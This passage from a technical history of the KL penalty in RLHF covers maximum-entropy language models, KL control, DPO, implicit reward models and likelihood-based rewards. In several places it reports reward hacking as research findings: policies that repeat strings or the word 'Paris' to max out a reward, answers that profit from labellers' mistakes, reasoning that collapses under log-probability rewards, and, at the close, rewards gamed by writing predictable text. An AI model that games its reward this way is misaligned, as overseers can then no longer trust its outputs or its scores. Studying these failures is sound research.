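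OpenAI's settings were much weaker than either of these. Ziegler's team rescaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. At 0.03, one extra point of reward multiplies a summary's probability, relative to another's, by about 300 trillion. The probabilities of whole summaries also differ enormously, so this factor is less extreme than it sounds. Over 75 tokens, an average difference of 0.44 nats per token would cancel it.

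A trained policy may also fall well short of the optimum. In the experiment with a sentiment classifier as the reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After PPO training on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still clearly below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could check this only for policies fairly close to the reference model, because the estimate would have needed too many samples for policies further away.

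### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style experiments it was also part of the task, since labellers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons a year later, adding that variety helps the policy explore during training instead of settling on one kind of summary.

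These effects come from two different parts of the penalty. Splitting the logarithm turns it into two bonuses:

−β × ln policy(y) + β × ln reference(y)

The first bonus is larger for responses that the policy rarely gives, so it encourages variety. The second is larger for responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, so it encourages fluent text. Without the first bonus, a policy for the three-response example with β at 1 would always give B, because B has the highest total of reward and log-probability (−0.20, compared with −0.51 for A and −0.30 for C).

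Ziegler's team trained two models on the sentiment score without using the reference model's probabilities. The first had no penalty, and the second had only a bonus for variety. In all three published examples, the first continued the story with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The second produced slightly more varied gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly tightly". The classifier rated the output of both as 99.97% likely to be positive, on average. The bonus for variety was therefore not enough to keep the text coherent, and the coherence of models trained with the full penalty must have come largely from the reference model's probabilities.

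An accident showed that the penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward is wrong. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

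The team also had trouble choosing β, because runs with the same β but different random starting points sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For the style tasks judged by people, the researchers instead set a target distance (6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text), and the program adjusted β during training to reach it. If the policy was at 12 nats when the target was 10, the program raised β by 2%, the largest change it could make in one step.

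### Whole-sentence language models

Speech researchers multiplied probabilities by exponentials for a different reason. An n-gram model uses only the last few words, so it misses the influence of the rest of the sentence or document. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, added "trigger pairs" such as "stock" and "bond", in which the first word makes the second more likely later in the same document.

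He combined triggers with n-grams using the principle of maximum entropy. Each source of information constrains the model, for example by setting how often "bond" should appear after "stock". The principle is to choose, among the models that meet every constraint, the one with the greatest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the constraints. This model is log-linear. It reduced perplexity on the *Wall Street Journal* by 32–39% and the error rate of Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser by 10–14%.

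A related principle starts from an existing model and selects, among the distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the smallest KL divergence from that model. Statisticians call this minimum discrimination information, after an older name for KL divergence. Stephen Della Pietra and three colleagues used it in 1992 to adapt a language model to the current document. According to the Natural Language Understanding Wiki, they also brought maximum entropy into language modelling.

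These models still predicted one word at a time. Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, objected that such models often took too much computing and were poorly suited to properties of a whole sentence. They modelled the probability of the whole sentence directly. The fullest account is by Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001), in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, whose model multiplies a baseline language model by an exponential of sentence features:

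P(s) = baseline(s) × e^(λ1 × f1(s) + … + λM × fM(s)) / Z

With a single feature equal to the reward and a weight of 1/β, this is the formula for the best policy in RLHF.

The weights, however, are fitted to a corpus. Suppose that 10% of the baseline model's sentences are questions, compared with 20% in the corpus. If a feature equals 1 for a question and 0 otherwise, the weight that matches the corpus is about 0.81, since e^0.81 is about 2.25. After division by the normalizing constant Z, each question is twice as probable as before and every other sentence is about 11% less probable, which brings questions to 20%. The relative probabilities of any two questions stay the same.

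In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) looked for useful features by comparing human text with text generated by a trigram model. They ran a simple parser over both and kept the grammatical features whose frequencies differed significantly. They found 6,798 such features in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, but these improved perplexity and recognition accuracy only slightly.

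Wang, Ou and Tan (2015), in *Trans-dimensional Random Fields for Language Modeling*, attribute the disappointing results partly to poor fitting. Training compares how often each feature occurs in the corpus with how often it occurs under the model. Estimating the frequency under the model requires sample sentences from it, and the sampling methods of the time were too inefficient to supply them. Sentence length made the problem worse, since the totals for different lengths could differ by a factor of 10^40 or more. Wang, Ou and Tan set the share of sentences of each length to match the training data. Their model made 9.1% fewer recognition errors than a standard four-word n-gram model and did about as well as a recurrent network.

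RLHF avoids this difficulty by training a policy that generates text one token at a time. Sampling from the policy is easy, and the penalised reward depends only on the policy's probability, the reference model's probability and the score, so there is no need to compute Z.

More importantly, the exponential serves a different purpose in the two methods. In a whole-sentence model, it corrects the baseline's frequencies until they match those in real text. In RLHF, no corpus determines the right average reward. Lowering β always raises the average reward as long as some responses score better than others, so the developer has to decide how far to lower it.

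The two problems are mathematically very close. Dymetman proves that a model of this form is also the closest distribution to the baseline of all those with the same feature averages. In the three-response example, the best policy for β = 1 has an average reward of 1.06, and it is the closest to the reference model of all distributions with that average. A developer who chooses β is therefore implicitly choosing an average reward.

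Speech researchers did not always fit the weights to corpus frequencies either. Lambert, Raj and Singh (2013), whose first author is not the Lambert who wrote the book on RLHF, credit Rosenfeld with pioneering whole-sentence models for speech recognition. They trained their own whole-sentence models with discriminative methods, which are closer to reward learning because they teach a model to separate good outputs from bad ones.

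### From control theory to GPT-2 through music

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to improve a recurrent network that had learned to compose by predicting the next note. Such networks tend to produce melodies that lack a theme and repeat notes too often. The rules of music theory could supply a reward, but no set of rules fully captures what makes a melody beautiful, so the researchers wanted to correct certain faults while keeping most of what the network had learned from real music.

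They found their method in KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems that are partly random. It maximises a reward while limiting the departure from a "prior policy", a default way of behaving. They cite Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and Konrad Rawlik for it. Their objective was

average reward / c − KL(new policy ‖ prior policy)

Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in the role of β.

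Jaques and colleagues adapted two algorithms, with the new step of using a trained sequence model as the prior. One algorithm had used the policy from the previous round of training as its prior, and the other a uniform distribution. They kept a fixed copy of the melody network and penalised the tuned network for departing from it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-2. Listeners found the tuned network's melodies significantly more pleasing than the original's. The same method increased the share of valid molecules produced by a network that generates chemical formulas.

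They cite translation research mainly as a contrast. They object that Ranzato's and Bahdanau's teams started from a supervised model but then let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned. This was acceptable if BLEU was exactly what one wanted, but risky if the reward was incomplete. Google's and Paulus's teams partly remedied this by mixing in a next-word loss, but that loss needs human-written texts. The KL penalty needs only the original model, so it also works for open-ended writing, where there is no correct text to imitate.

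Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to Jaques's papers on music and dialogue, and Stiennon and colleagues credit it to the dialogue paper. Jaques's team in turn names KL control as its source. The penalty therefore comes from control theory, but it keeps the tuned model close to an original model that comes from language modelling.

The resemblance to whole-sentence models seems to have arisen independently. Ziegler and colleagues do not cite Rosenfeld, and they state the formula for the best policy without giving a source. The same exponential form appears in physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution, so the two approaches may have a distant common source.

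Dymetman goes further, writing that researchers who fine-tune language models "largely rediscovered these results independently". This may be true of the formula but is misleading about the penalty. His short history goes from Todorov and Kappen to language model papers from 2021 onwards, leaving out the papers by Jaques and Ziegler that connect the two.

### Matching a distribution

Dymetman came to the formula from the older language research. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, multiplied a neural language model by a log-linear model and fitted the weights to match averages in the training data. They describe log-linear models as the mainstream of NLP before neural networks returned. Their model has the same form as Rosenfeld's, except that its baseline is neural. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*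 (2020) cites both works, so at least some researchers in this area knew of them.

Parshakova and colleagues tested the model on artificial strings of 30 zeros and ones that contained a particular pattern. With few training strings, a recurrent network had trouble learning the pattern, but a feature marking its presence made up for the missing data. The combined model was awkward to sample from, as Rosenfeld's had been, so they slowly drew a large set of strings from it and trained a second recurrent network on those. The second network generated strings quickly and, when there was little original data, had a much lower perplexity than the first.

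The next step was to change what a language model writes. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set conditions on GPT-2's output as a whole. In their example, every text must be about sport and half must mention a female character. They then looked for the distribution closest to GPT-2's that met both conditions. They present this as a generalisation of the maximum entropy principle and cite the papers by Jaques and Ziegler as earlier uses of a KL penalty, bringing the two lines of work together in one reference list.

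If every text must satisfy a condition, the closest distribution to GPT-2 is GPT-2 with the texts that fail it removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Ordinary reward maximisation can produce a very different result. In one test, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. The model learned to repeat the word as often as it could, even though one mention earned the full reward. The closest distribution would have kept all of GPT-2's ordinary sentences about Paris in their original proportions.

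For a condition on a proportion of texts, the solution multiplies GPT-2's probability for each text by the exponential of a weighted sum of the text's features. Khalifa and colleagues find the coefficients in this sum by drawing many texts from GPT-2, weighting each by its exponential, and adjusting the coefficients until the weighted averages of the features match the targets. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't find the coefficients, but once they are known, using the sum as the reward with β at 1 gives exactly the same best policy. Khalifa and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning can't enforce such a condition because it rewards each text separately, which is not quite right when there is a KL penalty.

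The two approaches also train the policy differently. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(policy ‖ best), whereas Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(target ‖ policy), with the distributions in the opposite order. Their version is cross-entropy training on text from the target distribution, which would be ordinary language model training if they could sample that text directly. Since they can't, they sample from a nearby model and weight each text to correct for the difference.

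The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters if the policy can't match its target exactly. Suppose the target is the best policy for β = 1 in the three-response example, and another policy never gives A and splits its probability equally between B and C. KL(policy ‖ target) is only 0.33 nats, but KL(target ‖ policy) is infinite, because the target gives A 28% of the time. The RLHF objective, which uses the first order, therefore penalises a policy much less for dropping some responses altogether. The version used by Khalifa and colleagues penalises such gaps heavily, and in their experiments it did better than strong rival methods on a combination of fluency, diversity and closeness to GPT-2.

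### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley justified the penalty differently in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The same year, Korbak published another paper with Dymetman, Elsahar and Germán Kruszewski on how reinforcement learning relates to distribution matching. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists both papers among its contributions.

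In this reading, the reference model is the prior, the distribution over text before any feedback. The exponential of the reward is evidence about which texts are good, and the best policy is the posterior, the distribution updated on that evidence. The noisy-channel formula in speech recognition has the same form, with a language model as the prior and a channel model providing the evidence.

Suppose a model writes text A 80% of the time and text B 20% of the time, and a classifier gives A a 10% chance of being inoffensive and B a 90% chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the best policy writes each text in proportion to its original probability multiplied by its chance of being inoffensive. The products are 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, so the policy writes B 69% of the time. A developer could get the same result without training by generating texts from the original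 model and keeping each with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive. Of 100 texts, about 8 copies of A and 18 of B would remain.

The Bayesian reading separates the question of which distribution the developer wants from the question of how to approximate it, whereas reinforcement learning combines the two. If a tuned model behaves badly, the target distribution may be wrong, or training may have failed to reach it. Developers can sometimes find out which by filtering or reweighting samples before they do any training.

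Korbak and his co-authors also doubted that reinforcement learning was the right framework. They argued that RLHF's success must come from distribution matching, because maximising reward alone produces degenerate text, while distribution matching works without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They added that even if one text were the best, nobody would want a language model that produced only that text.

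Some alignment researchers think a language model should usually output its single best guess, as a speech recogniser does, because a random choice among responses is no better than the response that looks best. If someone wants ten different attempts at a problem, they can reward variety directly, for instance by rewarding a solution that works given that the previous attempts failed. These researchers consider staying close to the text of the web an odd way to get variety. They see the penalty for moving away from the original model as a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement so that the reward model can keep up.

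OpenAI's practice gives this objection some support. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had every model choose its most probable token at each step, because this worked better than sampling at random. When someone will read a summary only once, there is little value in the model being able to produce a range of different ones.

Defenders of the Bayesian view reply that the objection assumes good feedback. For hard questions, such as whether a complicated statement is true, people may never be able to judge answers reliably. The answer they rate highest may then be the one that benefits most from their mistakes, and keeping the model close to existing text offers some protection against this. If the model is meant to predict the world, the reference distribution also matters for its own sake, since tuning should then narrow the model's predictions to the relevant cases without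 distorting them.

Part of the disagreement is about what a language model is for. Someone who wants the model to make decisions has little use for a distribution over them, but someone who wants it to store knowledge has reason to preserve the original probabilities. The Bayesian argument is also harder to apply to a model that searches the web or talks to a person, because what happens next depends partly on the outside world, and behaving correctly takes more than producing the right distribution of texts. Korbak's side accepted that a system that chooses actions should arguably settle on the best one in each situation.

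### Lost diversity and training without the penalty

The penalty does not guarantee varied output. In the three-response example, the reference model has a perplexity of 2.5. The best policy has a perplexity of 3.0 when β is 1, 2.3 when β is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 when β is 0.1. A tuned model can therefore lose variety even if training works perfectly, because a weak penalty makes a narrow policy the best one. Developers may also narrow the reference model before tuning. Ziegler's team adjusted GPT-2 to favour its more probable tokens because this improved the samples.

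In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in large models. The models tuned with RLHF coped better with prompts unlike those in training, but their responses were substantially less diverse. Better generalisation is a reason to accept some loss of diversity, at least for tasks where users want one good answer.

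Other developers have dropped the penalty, mostly when training models to reason. In 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of *DAPO*, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics problems, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. A pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, trained with this method, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

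This success is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning fails without distribution matching, but it is consistent with the reasons that OpenAI's teams gave in 2019 and 2020. A program that checks the final answer stays accurate however far the policy moves, but a reward model trained on human comparisons does not. Even without the penalty, the policy starts from a pretrained model, and the clipping in PPO and related algorithms limits how far each update can move it. Over many updates, though, the policy can still end up far from where it began.

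## Using language-model probabilities as the reward

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty expresses the policy in terms of the reward. Solving it for the reward turns any language model into a reward model, whose score for a text depends on the probability the language model gives it. Researchers have used this idea and several related ones to do without a separate scoring network. These methods all use the log-probability of a text, which speech engineers had used to rank candidate transcripts since the 1970s.

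### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the rearranged formula, in which the reward equals β × ln[best(y) / reference(y)] plus β × ln Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. The team put the model being trained in place of the best policy and used the difference as the margin in the pairwise logistic loss:

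m = β × (ln[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − ln[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

This method, known as DPO, trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Researchers call β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)] the implicit reward.

The earlier example with three possible responses shows that the formula recovers the right differences.

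| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy's probability, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Implicit reward | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus ln Z, which is 0.77. Suppose a labeller preferred C to A. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. For the best policy, the margin is 1.23 − (−0.77) = 2 and the loss is 0.13. With β at 0.1, the odds of C against A would have to grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, to reach the same margin.

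Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are weighted by β × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently gives to the labeller's choice. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since they then imply the same preferences and the same best policy. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

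DPO resembles Hopkins and May's method for tuning translation systems, but it compares two outputs by the difference in their log-probability ratios rather than in their weighted features. Its immediate source, however, is RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues take the loss from the Bradley-Terry model and credit the formula for the best policy to earlier work. They describe RLHF as "a convergence of two bodies of work", one on training language models by reinforcement learning and the other on learning from human preferences. They mention translation only as one of the tasks on which training with human preferences had improved performance.

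### Why paraphrases confuse an implicit reward model

A DPO-trained model can also rank texts that other systems wrote. In theory it should do this as well as a reward model with a scalar output, but several teams had found that it was less accurate on new data. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same comparisons and the same loss. The only difference was that the scalar-output models computed the score from the hidden vector at the end of the response, while the DPO-trained models computed it from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

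In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both the scalar and the implicit models ranked these responses perfectly. The researchers then expressed the same opinions in different words. The scalar models were still right every time, but the implicit models almost always preferred the disagreement. They were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

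This happens because the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position add up to one. Suppose the chosen response starts with "Yes" and the rejected one with "No". Raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability from other words that could start an agreeing answer, such as "Absolutely", while lowering the probability of "No" frees some for "Never". A scalar model avoids this because sentences with similar meanings produce similar lists of numbers, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

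Razin and colleagues studied responses of a single token, assuming that training changes only the last layer. They proved that the implicit rewards of any two tokens that never appeared in training stay equal, so the model can only guess between them. BLEU had a similar weakness, since it gives no credit for a correct synonym that the reference translation doesn't contain.

The team then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. The table gives their average accuracy.

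| Training data | Test data | Scalar output | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Unseen chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Unseen answers from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

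In the third row, the implicit models trained on chat were clearly better at judging mathematics and code, which is a reason not to take the paper's title too literally. Sensitivity to exact wording explains why they don't do worse when the whole subject changes, but not why they do better. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

They also tested a rival explanation. Raising an implicit reward means raising the probability of writing the response, so an implicit model might do badly on tasks where writing a correct answer is much harder than recognising one, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit models told correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than scalar models (98.0%), but produced no correct cycles. This is mathematically possible because, with β at 1, correct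 answers can score a full point above incorrect ones even if their total probability rises by no more than a factor of 2.7. For example, a model that wrote one correct cycle in a billion attempts might then write about three in a billion.

### Two routes to the same optimum

Developers of the most capable models almost always used two-stage RLHF, even though DPO aims for the same policy and the extra stage of reinforcement learning therefore seems unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same result if the optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. Information theory also seems to favour DPO, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more text adds no human judgements.

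The team compared one-stage and two-stage training on Stiennon's summarisation task, using the DPO loss for both so that the choice of algorithm could not explain the difference. In one-stage training, the language model trained on the human comparisons. In two-stage training, a scalar reward model trained on those comparisons first. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the language model trained on that pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones.

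| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on pairs picked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on human comparisons, then on picked pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The two-stage method performed better at both sizes without additional human feedback. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

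The evidence for this explanation is mostly evidence against the alternatives. The researchers found evidence against three of them: that reinforcement learning keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that it makes optimisation easier, and that a reward model can use a wider range of data. They say only that they found the least evidence against their own explanation. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment also limits the explanation, because it shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may explain why DPO produces weaker language models, but not why implicit reward models rank texts less accurately. Dependence on exact wording may contribute to both problems.

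### Treating alignment as distribution learning

DPO also shares a weakness with RLHF. If every labeller in the data prefers C to A, the loss keeps falling as the margin between them grows, and reaches its minimum only when the policy never gives A. Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the standard objective encourages such degenerate solutions and has no good theoretical justification. They propose treating comparisons as evidence about an ideal language model and estimating that model's probabilities.

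*Beyond RLHF* (2025), which develops the same framework, uses the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, where the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. It then relates these strengths to the ideal model's probabilities, and in the simplest case sets them equal. If the ideal model would produce A 3% of the time and B 1% of the time, people prefer A to B 75% of the time. Alignment then becomes the original task of statistical language modelling, estimating a probability distribution over texts, except that the data are comparisons instead of a corpus.

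Yun and colleagues prove that, with each of three training objectives, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. One of them, preference distillation, matched or beat RLHF and DPO in all their experiments.

This assumption is strong. A long, excellent answer usually has a far lower probability than a short, mediocre one because it contains more tokens, so people's preferences can't simply follow the probabilities of whole texts. *Beyond RLHF* discusses whether its preference model is too strong, and argues that the link to the ideal model makes the guarantees possible and that the approach can accommodate more general preference models.

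Others had already described RLHF in terms of a target distribution. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it, much as Korbak and his co-authors did. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses unpaired collections of preferred and non-preferred responses to train the model to match the distribution of the preferred ones. The paper calls that distribution "true human preference", but specifies that the term refers only to what the annotators preferred, not to a preference that all people share.

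### Reward models that answer yes or no

A language model can also judge a text by answering a question about it. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave a model a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" with the ordinary next-token loss, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the score depends on a single token that is the same for every solution, it avoids the trouble with paraphrases. Razin's team found that their main conclusions about scalar models also held for models that score text this way.

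Because the model can still generate text, it can reason before it answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version to check a solution step by step before giving a verdict. For each solution, they generated 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them.

One of their examples is about Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services at $10 each, two of them with a 20% discount. The error in the proposed solution is to overlook the word "each" and count $8 for the discounted pair instead of $16, which makes his savings $42 instead of $34. A standard verifier, which outputs a score without writing anything, gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the version that reasoned first gave it 0.0015. The improvement was smaller on a harder algebra problem, where the standard verifier gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the version that reasoned first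 gave it 0.438.

A language model wrote the explanations used in training. When it was asked only to check a solution, it often wrote poor explanations that reached the right verdict by luck, since a guess is right half the time. The team therefore also gave it a correct solution and kept only the explanations that ended in the right verdict. The verifier was never given the correct solution.

Using a verifier of this kind to choose among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The researchers also added a second next-token loss to train their verifiers to write correct solutions, as Askell's team had done with its preference models.

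Stiennon's team named no source for best-of-n. In a later paper on reward models, Zhang and colleagues connect the method with older research on reranking by citing a 2005 paper in which Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson reranked a parser's candidate analyses of a sentence.

### Scoring reasoning by the answer it leads to

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) has a generative verifier compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. Other researchers use no verifier. Instead, the policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer, which should be higher when the reasoning is good.

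*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy's own answer with the reference answer, keeps the reasoning before it, and averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. Multiplying the probabilities would make the result depend too much on the least likely token. If the token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, their product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05, a change that may reflect only the choice between two synonyms, makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

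Some answers are easy to guess without reasoning. The team therefore subtracts the score that the reference answer gets when it directly follows the question. If the average probability is 0.8 with the reasoning and 0.6 without it, the reward is 0.2. The team also leaves out questions on which all the policy's attempts receive similar rewards, since the policy learns little from them.

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Its average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with rule-based checks of the answers gave 52.6, and a rival method with a specially trained verifier gave 52.0. When Yu and colleagues used the product of the token probabilities as the reward instead of their average, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the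 original model's 41.4.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares probabilities with log-probabilities as rewards. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the reference answer after its own reasoning.

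| Reward | Correct, taking the most probable token each time | Correct, sampling at random | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |
| Average token log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 |
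| Supervised fine-tuning, without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 |

All the rewards gave similar success rates when the model took the most probable token each time, but the perplexities differed greatly. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to a probability reward but 2.3 to a log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probabilities therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. It does worse when it samples at random, because it then gives the less likely answers more often.

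These results match an old finding from speech recognition, that perplexity can improve without error rates improving, and vice versa. In another of the experiments, a Qwen model trained on right-or-wrong rewards went from 14.0% correct to 38.3%, while its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 34.9. Low perplexity is also less independent evidence that log-probability rewards work well, since they reward almost exactly what perplexity measures.

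The plain probability reward failed on long answers such as proofs. Any particular proof has such a tiny probability that the reward is almost zero whatever the model does, and Llama's perplexity on proofs stayed at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning also reached 3.04. The results matched because the model trained with the log-probability reward had almost stopped reasoning, and its average reasoning length had fallen from 474 tokens to 9. The update for a log-probability reward combines reinforcement learning on the reasoning with ordinary next-token training on the reference answer, so without the reasoning only the next-token training remains.

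Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this collapse to the original model, which gave reference answers higher log-probabilities after shorter reasoning. On short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the collapse on long answers, but the results got worse. They mention another study in which a related reward beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

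They conclude that log-probability is the only kind of reward that works well in every setting. This is a little stronger than their results support, since rewarding average token probability gave a perplexity of 3.05 on proofs and did about as well as the other rewards on MATH.

### Dividing by length

Each token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so comparing whole probabilities favours short texts. Suppose one translation has five tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has ten, each with probability 0.6. Their log-probabilities are −3.47 and −5.11, so a search for the most probable translation picks the first. Dividing each by its number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.51, so the second scores higher.

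Translation researchers accounted for length in more than one way. Och and Ney's log-linear model included the number of words as a feature, so the amount each extra word added to the score was learned in training. Google's 2016 translation system divided the log-probability by a power of the length during search. Askell and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over tokens when they used an imitation model to choose between texts. Perplexity was already calculated by averaging over tokens, so their use of an average is weak evidence that they borrowed the idea from translation search.

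DPO adds up a response's token log-probabilities without dividing by its length. This does no harm at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and every implicit reward is zero. But small changes build up over a long response. If the policy's log-probability rises 0.01 nats per token above the reference model's, a response of 1,000 tokens gains 10 nats and one of 100 tokens gains 1. With β at 0.1, the longer response's implicit reward is 0.9 higher, which gives it a 71% predicted probability of being preferred. SimPO, a 2024 variant, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward.

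Dividing log-probability by length matters less when the reward is based on a reference answer. In the MATH results, total and average log-probability did equally well. Yu and colleagues note that the division is redundant with GRPO, which standardises rewards within a group of responses to one prompt. Every response in the group is scored on the same reference answer, so dividing by its length scales all the rewards equally, and standardising removes that scaling.

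However, GRPO also divides by length. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for GRPO that averages each response's update over its tokens. If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer get the same penalty, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the correction, which makes long mistakes harder to unlearn. Oat-Zero, one of the systems that Yu's team compared with its own, removes this division.

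### Rewarding predictable text

A reference answer is fixed, so the policy can raise the answer's probability only by changing the reasoning before it. If the reward is instead the likelihood of the policy's own response, the policy can increase its reward by writing something predictable. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) showed how severe this problem can be.

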